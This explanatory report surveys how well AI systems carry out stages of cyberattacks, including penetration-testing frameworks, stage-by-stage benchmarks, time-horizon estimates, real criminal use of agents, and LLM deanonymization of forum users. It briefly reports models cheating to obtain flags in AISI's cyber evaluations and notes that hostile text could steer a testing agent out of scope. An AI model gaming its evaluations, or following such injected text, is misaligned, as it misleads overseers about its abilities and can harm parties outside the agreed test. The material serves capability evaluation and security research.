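# Which stages of a security attack AI can carry out: penetration testing, social engineering, physical entry and hardware

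## What are the stages of an attack, and what counts as an AI performing one?

A penetration test is an attack on an organisation's systems, made with its permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a test to seeing a doctor, who can treat high blood pressure before it does harm. Testers use many of the same methods as criminals and spies, but their work is legal because they have permission. Some tests cover only the network, while others also cover the staff, the doors of the building and the devices that the organisation makes or uses.

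Researchers have been trying to hand this work to language models since 2023. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. A single test may involve reading public records, breaking into a server and talking one's way past a receptionist, so whether AI can do a penetration test has to be answered separately for each stage. The answer also depends on how much of the work a person did.

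### How a penetration test runs

A penetration test begins with an agreement about scope, meaning what the testers may attack and how. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) is the rulebook for firms that test British government departments and critical infrastructure. It requires the firm and the customer to agree on the target system, the threats to imitate and the types of test to run. The firm describes its tools in advance, and both sides agree on a realistic amount of time. If the customer puts a critical machine off limits, the firm has to assess it another way, for instance by comparing its software version with known vulnerabilities. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* describes scoping as one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test.

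Customers also choose where the testers start and who knows about the test. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) summarises the official US guidance on both. An external test starts outside the organisation's defences, often with a search of public information. An internal test starts behind them, often from an ordinary user account. A covert test is run with only senior management's permission and without the IT staff's knowledge, so it also measures how the staff respond. Covert tests cost more and do not find every weakness.

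The starting point matters in any claim about AI, because a system that begins with a working account on the internal network has not shown whether it can gain access on its own.

During a CHECK test, the firm typically plays several attackers. As an outsider, it tries to reach a machine and obtain credentials for it. As an insider, it tries to gain extra privileges, defeat the monitoring, and then move to other machines and networks. The testers must not deliberately damage anything, they stay in contact with the customer throughout, and afterwards they remove what they left behind as far as they can. The customer then receives a report with a summary for non-technical readers, a record of which machines were in and out of scope, and findings ordered so that the customer can plan repairs. This report is the customer's main reason for the test, but lists of attack stages omit it because criminals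 have no use for one.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

The best-known of those lists is the kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted from American military targeting doctrine while they worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example from conference proceedings and mailing lists.
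2. Weaponisation: the intruder combines a remote-control program with an exploit, which is code or input that turns a software weakness into unauthorised access or control.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's incident team saw it arrive mostly through email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, either through a software weakness or because a user falls for a trick.
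5. Installation: the intruder leaves a back door for later use.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which opens a live connection.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder takes data, disrupts systems, or uses the machine as a "hop point" to reach others.

Hutchins and colleagues called the stages of an attack a chain because an intruder must complete every one, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any of them. Even a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the software's maker, gains an intruder little if the defenders already recognise the server that the intruder's back door contacts. Hutchins and colleagues also observed that the most serious intrusions of the time needed a person at the keyboard once the connection was open, which is work an AI might do instead.

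MITRE, an American research organisation, began a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, the "why" of an action, from techniques, the "how". Getting hold of passwords is a tactic, for which there are many techniques. MITRE now lists fifteen tactics for company systems: reconnaissance, resource development (preparing the means for an attack), initial access (the first foothold inside), execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others in the same network), collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under these tactics. Older studies count fourteen tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment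 only in its April *Updates* (2026).

Much of the detail that ATT&CK adds to the kill chain covers what attackers do after entry. In the kill chain, lateral movement is one possible use of the last stage, whereas ATT&CK has separate headings for lateral movement, password theft and privilege escalation.

### Where the lists fall short

Real attacks often don't follow this order. The University of Tulsa's *Understanding the Stages of the Cyber Kill Chain* (2026) lists common criticisms of the model. One is that an insider, such as an employee who steals data, already has an account and a badge and can begin at the last stage. Another is that the kill chain centres on malicious software crossing a company's perimeter, and many companies no longer have a single perimeter. They keep email and files with cloud providers, where an intruder with a stolen password can sign in without delivering or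 installing anything.

An attack can also loop. An intruder who has taken a second machine looks around again, finds new passwords and repeats the process. The Infosec Institute's *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework* explains that attackers skip tactics, take them out of order and return to them, and that MITRE deliberately leaves its tactics unordered for that reason. Hutchins and colleagues do allow for a loop through their hop point, though their list has no separate stage for it.

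Not every attack is a strict chain of stages, and intruders can often bypass one, so a single stage that AI can't carry out doesn't always stop an attack by AI alone. For example, an AI that can't physically enter a building is stopped only if physical entry is the only way in.

Both lists grew out of network intrusions, and they give limited coverage to attacks involving people, buildings and hardware. ATT&CK already had an entry for phishing, but it added social engineering as a whole, which means deceiving people into giving access, information or money, as a separate technique only in April 2026. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) lists it under Stealth. None of the fifteen tactics concerns getting into a building. MITRE's *Hardware Additions* covers devices that an attacker plants by hand, and notes that public reports of real attackers doing this are scarce, though many penetration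 testers do it. MITRE compiles its catalogue mainly from published reports of incidents, so the limited coverage may reflect what victims notice and publish as much as what attackers do.

Testers use wider definitions. In a red team exercise, a group imitates a real adversary against the whole organisation. US guidance, as relayed by the testing company BreachLock, allows the group to attack hardware and firmware (the software stored in a device that runs its hardware), phone employees, look over their shoulders and talk to them in person.

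### One company, ten tasks

Calder Controls, a company invented here to illustrate the stages, has 400 employees, an office with a reception desk, and a line of refrigeration controllers that it sells to supermarkets. It hires a firm to test the security of all three, and the work consists of ten tasks.

| Task | Finished when | Kill chain stage | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the internet-facing systems | The testers have a list that Calder confirms | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
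| 2. Profile the staff | They know who holds which job and which access | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| 3. Write a message to one employee | The employee does what it asks | Delivery | Initial Access |
| 4. Telephone the help desk | The help desk grants access it should refuse | None fits well | Initial Access |
| 5. Exploit a server | The testers control the server | Exploitation | Initial Access |
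| 6. Move through the network | They reach the machine agreed as the goal | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| 7. Follow an employee through a door | A tester stands inside without a pass | None | None |
| 8. Plant a device | The device gives the testers a connection from inside | Delivery | Initial Access |
| 9. Extract a key from a controller's chip | The testers hold the secret key | None | None fits well |
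| 10. Write the report | Calder can plan its repairs from it | None | None |

Testers call the third task spear phishing, because the message is for one recipient, and the fourth voice phishing. The second column is needed because studies of AI do not always measure the same thing. A message may convince a panel of judges but fail to get an employee to act on it. Similarly, a model may correctly describe how to attack a server but fail to get control of it.

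### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Early systems described by He and colleagues, such as PentestGPT, could reason about an attack and keep track of it from phase to phase, but a person had to run every command and report the result back. In an agent, software does this instead. It connects the model to tools, such as a terminal, a network scanner or a web browser, and runs the commands the model produces. The model receives the output as new text and chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Dev and Nath, 2026) calls this the observe–plan–act loop. At Calder, an agent might use a scanner to find which services are running, read that one server has outdated software, and decide to check that server first. A long test produces a lot of text, so some agents store notes in a separate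 memory or summarise their progress as they go. Other systems use one agent to plan and several more to carry out the plan.

Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the fragments of words by which developers measure and price a model's text. A token budget caps how many tokens the agent may use in one attempt. An agent that fails on a small budget may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens before finishing.

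### Three degrees of involvement

AI can take part in a task to three degrees. It can advise a person, who makes the decisions and acts on them. It can carry out one assigned stage unaided, from a starting point to a goal that a person has set. Or it can carry out a chain of stages unaided and decide when to move from one to the next.

A tester attacking Calder's server who describes an error to a chatbot and tries its suggestion is getting advice. If the tester gives an agent the server's address and the agent takes control of the server without further help, the tester has assigned it a stage. In the third case, the tester supplies only the agreed scope, and the agent finds the server, breaks in and continues to the target machine. The same scale applies to hardware. A model that explains chip measurements to an engineer is advising, whereas a system that operates the laboratory equipment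 and recovers the key has carried out the stage.

Human approval makes it harder to decide whether an AI performed a stage itself. In PentestGPT, according to Dev and Nath, a person checks the model's proposed actions before they run. This check is sensible because an agent reads text from machines that somebody else controls, and hostile text could steer it towards targets outside the scope of the test. The agent has still done the work if the person only ever approves its actions, but once the person corrects a step or supplies a missing fact, the AI is only advising, at least for that step. Help given before the attack also matters, because an agent that receives a password or a map of the network starts further along than one that has to find them.

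An attack is usually called end-to-end if it covers every stage from the given starting point to the goal without human help in between. Completing the whole attack is harder than completing any one stage. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of six stages, and the stages are independent, it completes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With a second try at each stage, the figure rises to 0.99⁶, or about 94%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real stages depend on one another and a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Since scores on single stages are a poor guide to performance on the whole attack, evaluators test both single stages, as in Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework, and whole attacks, on simulated networks called cyber ranges that are built for practising or measuring attacks.

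AI developers draw similar lines when they decide which models need extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that its members' thresholds centre on two abilities: helping people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and running whole attacks without human intervention. These correspond roughly to the first and third degrees. The second also appears, for example in a Meta threshold for finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-days automatically. But company thresholds also depend on factors other than the AI's degree of involvement, such as the attacker's skill and the difficulty of the target. A model can reach the top of Microsoft's four-level scale by helping an unskilled attacker against major vulnerabilities or an expert against hardened targets, and in both cases it may only be giving advice. The Forum also acknowledges that "significant"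 help has no settled meaning, so each developer must judge for itself.

Counting the stages of an attack also does not measure how much of it the AI did. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, and the median account used 16 techniques. The attacker they scored as most dangerous used 30, but several accounts they rated low-risk used more. This attacker differed by having built software around the model that let it run the stages itself. The risk score is Anthropic's own, and Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures do not describe attackers in general. Their criticism of ATT&CK does not depend on the score, however. The version they used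 had no entry for an AI that links stages together and decides when to change course. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE still defines a technique as how an attacker reaches a goal, so an entry may not show whether a person or a model made the decisions.

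## How is an AI tested stage by stage?

Evaluators use three kinds of test to measure what an AI can do in an attack. The first uses puzzles that each isolate one skill. The second covers a single stage, and the AI is given the correct output of the previous stage. In the third, the AI attempts the whole attack from start to finish. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a score means little without knowing which kind of test produced it.

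### Puzzles, single stages and whole attacks

Capture-the-flag challenges are security puzzles in which the designer hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately weak system. Whoever submits the flag solves the puzzle. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes its puzzles in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Each covers one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or dissecting a network protocol. Irregular keeps the puzzles private and avoids overlap with published ones, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory.

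Puzzles are easy to run and score, but they leave out the search for a target, because the agent already knows that a weakness exists and roughly where it is. A tester at Calder Controls doesn't know this and may spend a day on a server that turns out to be secure. A model may also cheat and get the flag without the skill that the puzzle was meant to test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

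In a stage-level test of whether an agent can exploit Calder's server, the evaluator tells the agent which weakness the server has. Poor reconnaissance therefore can't cause a low score. But the agent never has to work from its own incomplete notes or recover from its own wrong guess, so good scores on every stage don't guarantee that it can carry out the stages in sequence.

An end-to-end run tests whether an agent can get from one stage to the next, but if the agent fails, the result doesn't show where. An agent that never found the server gets the same result as one that found it but couldn't break in. Partial credit helps, so AISI divides The Last Ones, its simulation of an attack on a company network, into 32 steps.

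Success in an end-to-end run does not show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope, used a practical amount of time and money, or could overcome defences that the test left out, according to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Irregular scores evasion separately in its FrontierCyber tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost no progress in evasion, with 52% for GPT-6 Astra against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

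The choice of test can change a model's rank. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model with downloadable weights, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks. On the longer cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6.

### Google DeepMind's search for the expensive stage

A set of puzzles is more informative if the puzzles resemble the hard parts of real attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, therefore started from the attacks. At Google DeepMind they analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Together with other records of serious incidents, these gave them seven typical attack chains:

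- phishing
- malicious software such as ransomware
- denial of service, where attackers overload a service until it fails
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, where attackers slip database commands into a website's input
- attacks with a zero-day
- cross-site scripting, where attackers plant code in a web page that other people visit

They chose these chains for how common and how damaging they are, and for how much AI might help with them.

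For each chain, the researchers then looked for the bottleneck, the stage that takes attackers the most time, effort or expertise. They used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how demanding each phase was, relative to the others, in past cases. The bottleneck matters because it limits who can attack. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months, which keeps most attackers from trying. If AI did the same work in a day, many more people could carry out the attack, whereas speeding up a stage that is already easy would change little. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians price a basket of goods, and evaluators could similarly price a basket of attacks and track how AI changes the total.

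To test the framework, Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished puzzles aimed at the bottlenecks, with at most 30 commands for each. It solved 11: both trivial puzzles, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (which includes avoiding detection), 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The model often made small syntax errors or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed. They concluded that it could make attackers faster but gave them no breakthrough ability.

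Much stronger models have since beaten those scores, but the method is still useful. It is also unfinished, because it measures how often an agent succeeds without measuring what an attack costs. An agent that solves 6% of exploitation puzzles might still lower an attacker's costs if each attempt is nearly free.

Rodriguez and colleagues also complain that evaluators focus mostly on exploitation. They found reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside) under-researched, although AI showed promise in all three. A wider survey by Nie and colleagues covers 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and sorts them into eleven kinds of task. Its overview of security work has headings for finding vulnerabilities, offensive testing, monitoring and response, analysis of low-level code, and repair. It has none for deceiving staff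 or getting into a building, partly because the survey is about software and systems. The largest part of the evidence therefore doesn't cover attacks through Calder's help desk or front door.

### PentestEval: a score for each stage

The developers of most early penetration-testing agents reported a single success rate. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these agents and found that all had been judged only by their final outcome. The paper's own benchmark scores each stage separately. It uses 12 vulnerable web systems modelled on real incidents, one of them with a zero-day vulnerability. Security experts attacked each system by hand and agreed on the correct output for each stage, which produced 346 tasks.

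PentestEval divides an attack into six stages. Standard tools carry out the first, information collection, and every model receives the same profile of the target, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model gathers that information itself. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the other five stages.

| Stage | What the score measures | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 | 0.41 (Claude 3.7) |
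| Filter out those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 | 0.78 (Claude 3.7) |
| Decide what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 | 0.34 (Qwen-Max) |
| Write the exploit | Share that achieve their purpose | 0.26 | 0.44 (Qwen-Max) |
| Repair a broken exploit | Share that then run without errors | about 0.6 | 0.81 (GPT-OSS-120b) |

Overlap here means the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items across the two. If the experts and the model each list four weaknesses and two match, there are six different weaknesses and the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A repaired exploit counted if it ran, even if it didn't work, so the repair score is more lenient than it looks.

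Deciding what to attack next was the models' weakest point. The average model scored 0.25, about the same as simply ranking the flaws by their published severity (0.245). Models tended to judge each flaw by itself and overlook that one might depend on another. For example, some flaws can be reached only after logging in as an administrator. When Yang and colleagues told the models what each step should accomplish, the average score doubled to 0.50.

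They then ran complete attacks, with GPT-4o in every system. A simple pipeline that passed each stage's output to the next succeeded in 31% of runs. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% with human experts carrying out its suggestions, while two fully autonomous agents, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3%.

The most useful experiment replaced the pipeline's work with the experts' answers, one stage after another. With the correct list of weaknesses, success rose from 31% to 50%. Adding correct filtering raised it to 53%, and adding the correct choice of what to attack next raised it to 67%. (Based on the paper's counts of successful runs, these three improved figures should each be at least five points higher, but their order would stay the same.) About a third of attacks still failed with all that help, so writing a working exploit was also an obstacle.

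All nine models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what AI can do in December 2026. The experiment with the experts' answers is still a good way to find out which stage limits a system. It also shows how much a poor early stage can worsen a system's results, even when the later stages stay the same.

### Is reconnaissance harder than exploitation?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, used the same idea to compare two stages. They set up 70 web systems, each with a publicly known vulnerability, and rebuilt each one before every run. An agent first had to identify the vulnerability by its number in the public catalogue. If it failed, the researchers gave it the number and tested whether it could then carry out the attack. They ran the agents with and without a library of verified example exploits.

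Two agents faced all 70 systems, with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro. Five agents, all using Gemini 3 Pro, faced a subset of 50. Yu and colleagues report that exploitation succeeds up to 90% of the time, while reconnaissance levels off at about 50%, and they conclude that reconnaissance is the bottleneck. However, the 90% belongs to the best agent with the library, and the 50% to agents without it. The results for the 50 systems look quite different when compared like for like:

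| Agent | Reconnaissance, no library | Exploitation, no library | Reconnaissance, with library | Exploitation, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

Without the library, four of the five agents did about equally well at both stages, and only Hexstrike-AI was clearly better at exploitation. With the library, no agent was better at exploitation than at reconnaissance, and four were worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that reconnaissance is the harder stage, but much better evidence that both stages depend on having the right examples available. The library would probably help less at Calder if the weakness were in the company's own software and nobody had catalogued it.

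In 51 of the study's cases without the library, an agent failed to identify the vulnerability but exploited it once it knew its number. An end-to-end test would have recorded these cases only as failures, without showing that the agent could exploit the vulnerability.

The software around the model also mattered. With the library and all 70 systems, CyberStrikeAI exploited 77% of the targets using Gemini 3 Pro and 64% using GPT-5. In Hexstrike-AI, the same change of model lowered the figure by only about four percentage points. Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so these percentages are also out of date.

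### The arithmetic of long attacks

At the same success rate per step, an attack of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, is less likely to succeed than one of six stages. If the attack needs every step and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³², which is about 19% for p = 0.95 and about 72% for p = 0.99. A model that is slightly more reliable at each step can therefore do far better on the whole attack.

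The formula allows only one try at each step. A second independent try at every step raises the 19% to 0.9975³², or about 92%. Another route around a blocked step has the same effect as another try.

Noticing and fixing a mistake during an attempt helps an agent much more than starting over, because the agent keeps the progress it has made. Two complete attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, give only a 35% chance that at least one succeeds.

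Retries help that much only if the attempts are independent. An agent that doesn't understand a protocol will probably fail at it the second time too. If an attack has 31 steps that always succeed and one that never does, the average success rate per step is about 97%. The formula then gives the attack a 36% chance of working, but it never works. The formula can also be too pessimistic. If one stolen password opens ten machines, ten steps succeed together, and counting them as separate risks makes the attack look harder than it is.

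Multiplying an AI's scores on each stage can give a very poor estimate of how often the whole attack succeeds. In PentestEval, GPT-4o scored 0.39, 0.65, 0.27 and 0.27 on the four stages from gathering weaknesses to writing the exploit. The product is about 0.02, yet the GPT-4o pipeline succeeded in 31% of runs. One reason is that most of these scores aren't probabilities. A list of weaknesses that overlaps only 39% with the experts' list may still contain the one the attack needs.

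### Time horizons

Many evaluators now use the time horizon to compare models from different years. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains AISI's method. AISI timed experts on over a third of its self-contained cyber tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then used a model's success rates on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate was 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself may be faster or slower.

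AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of how fast the horizon grows. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of nearly sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

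Part of the difficulty was that AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Once a model solves nearly every task, its results no longer show the limit of its ability.

Other estimates of the pace are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The best models it tested had a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate, which isn't comparable with AISI's horizons at 80%. For software engineering, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. Because these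 estimates broadly agree, the rapid growth is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of tasks. They don't show how quickly AI is improving against defended networks, since AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

### What a larger token budget changes

AISI's estimates use a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable between models, but this also lowers the scores. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The estimated speed of progress also depends partly on the limit. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper, so the horizon doubles in roughly five-eighths of the time.

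The underlying data come from tests of ten models on 71 puzzles, with five attempts at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed them alongside tests in mathematics, medicine and software. It found that newer models usually gain more from a large token budget, so tests with a small one may increasingly understate what the best models can do. In these runs, the evaluators told an agent whether it had completed the task, but not whether it was getting closer. Real attackers have no evaluator to tell them this, but they can often tell that they have succeeded when they take control of a machine.

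AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with Irregular, finds that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, a larger budget made less difference because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake, and the extra tokens mostly added cost.

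A tight limit on tokens or commands affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had 30 commands for each puzzle, which is very few by this standard. Irregular's later tests allowed 1,000 turns.

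METR (2026) argues that a single score is enough when extra spending hardly changes the result, but that a measure has to take spending into account when the returns are high. Irregular has proposed one such measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost every attempt fails, and it falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts that can no longer succeed.

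Cost per success is close to the price that Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to track. In AISI's tests with the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average. An agent that succeeded once in ten attempts would score poorly on a benchmark, but each success would cost only about $100. Whether a real attacker could pay so little depends on whether anyone notices the nine failed attempts.

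## What can AI do in reconnaissance and planning?

During reconnaissance at Calder Controls, the testers want to know which systems face the internet, who works there and what they can access, and what the buildings look like. AI already does much of the work of finding exposed systems, including in real attacks. It can learn more about people who have put more about themselves online. It is weakest at finding out what a place looks like up close.

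### Exposed systems

Software scanned networks automatically long before language models existed. A scanner finds machines that respond over the internet and records their responses. A language model chooses what to scan and interprets the results. Nie and colleagues describe one agent that writes queries for a search engine of internet-connected systems, and another, HPTSA, that scouts the target and then decides which specialist agents to send.

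AI reconnaissance works reliably on easy targets. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on Metasploitable 2, a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. The agent found the services and their versions so consistently that the researchers saw no need to log its reconnaissance. Later, the model gave plausible names for attack modules that didn't exist, so the researchers had to check each name against a list of 3,253 real ones.

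On harder targets, AI agents have trouble interpreting scan results. Without a library of examples, the agents that Yu and colleagues tested identified only about half of the vulnerabilities, mainly because they missed the relevant details in long, messy scanner output. The library helped by letting them match software versions to known flaws. The test was also stricter than real work, since an agent had to give each flaw's exact catalogue number. A tester can use the fact that Calder's server runs outdated software even without the number.

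Attackers are using these abilities now. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's threat analysts in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The AI managed vulnerability scanning and fixed technical problems as they arose. The analysts also found a server with a reconnaissance framework that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, another attacker used a platform based on PentAGI, an open-source testing agent, to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October 2026.

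An agent that misses half of all weaknesses is still useful to a criminal who scans thousands of companies and needs only a few victims. It is much less useful to the firm that Calder hires, because Calder wants to find all its weaknesses. Google's analysts also say that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). They work quickly, but the traffic they leave behind makes them easier to catch.

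### People and anonymous accounts

Much of a staff profile comes from pages where people give their own names and jobs. Linking an anonymous account to a name is harder. If a Calder engineer complains about the company's controllers on a forum under a pseudonym, the posts could help an attacker, but only if the attacker can tell where the engineer works.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the result to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, for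 work that could take a human investigator hours.

These users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to stay anonymous. The agent did worse on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists, and the researchers checked the names by hand and judged 9 correct.

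AI can identify people much more easily when they have written more. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's posts into two sets, and tested whether their system could match the sets. With the threshold set so that 90% of the proposed matches were right, the system matched 3% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

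*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with a well-known 2008 method for linking records in this way. The task was to find one customer among 1,000 anonymous Netflix records from a few film ratings, which the researchers had deliberately made inexact. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found 79.2% of the customers, Claude 4.5 found 53.3%, and the older method found 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, all of them found at least 97%. So only one of the two models clearly beat the older method, and only when data was scarce. The larger change is that the agents needed no specialist to design the matching procedure.

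Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories from a 2006 AOL leak, and it identified 10 people whose identities they could confirm from public evidence. They had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25% success rate does not apply to search histories in general. In a separate test with 20 invented cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16, although nobody had asked it to identify anyone.

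The most recent of these studies, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), covers more models. It used 822 artificial interviews, generated from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. Of the 15 combinations of models and settings tested, the best five named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. The models also rated their own confidence. High-confidence claims from the six strongest combinations were right 89–97% of the time, so an attacker could keep those and discard the rest.

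Most failures happened during the search. Once the right name appeared in the search results, the agents picked it out 91% of the time, but even the best set-up got the name into its results for only 53% of the interviews. With web search turned off, three models with downloadable weights still named 15–28% of the people from memory. Wen and Li also applied standard software for masking names, places and organisations to 143 interviews that at least one set-up had solved, and at least one still solved 85% of them.

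When an agent had the right name in its results but chose a different answer, it usually named a specific wrong person. A tester who trusts such an answer may approach a stranger who has no connection to Calder and never agreed to the test.

The 47–48% figure applies to people with a findable public presence. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection and found 43 matches that passed their checks, or 3.4%. They used a smaller model for the direct attempts, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that many people say too little, or have too little about them online, for an agent to find them.

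Besides identifying employees, Calder's testers need to know what each one can access, and a job title only partly indicates that. None of these studies measured whether a model can work out an employee's access. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers use language models to profile targets, and some phishing experiments also automate the profiling.

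### Photographs and places

Calder's office address is public, but a photograph an employee posts might show a warehouse or test site that the company doesn't advertise. Models can often work out roughly where such a photograph was taken, and sometimes precisely where. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models and found 61% accuracy on images like those on social media, but poor results on ordinary street views.

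Precise locations are harder to identify. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California, many of them at private homes, and asked models for the address. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the distance used in California's privacy law, though an area that size can contain hundreds of buildings. Models that reason before answering met this standard for 11.6% of the photographs on average with one guess and 15.0% with three. GPT-5 reached 22% with three guesses. The reasoning models did about twice as well as ordinary people who could search the internet. The models were worse at locating homes than the backgrounds of selfies taken elsewhere, and did worst when the only clues were in a reflection. The study tested 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

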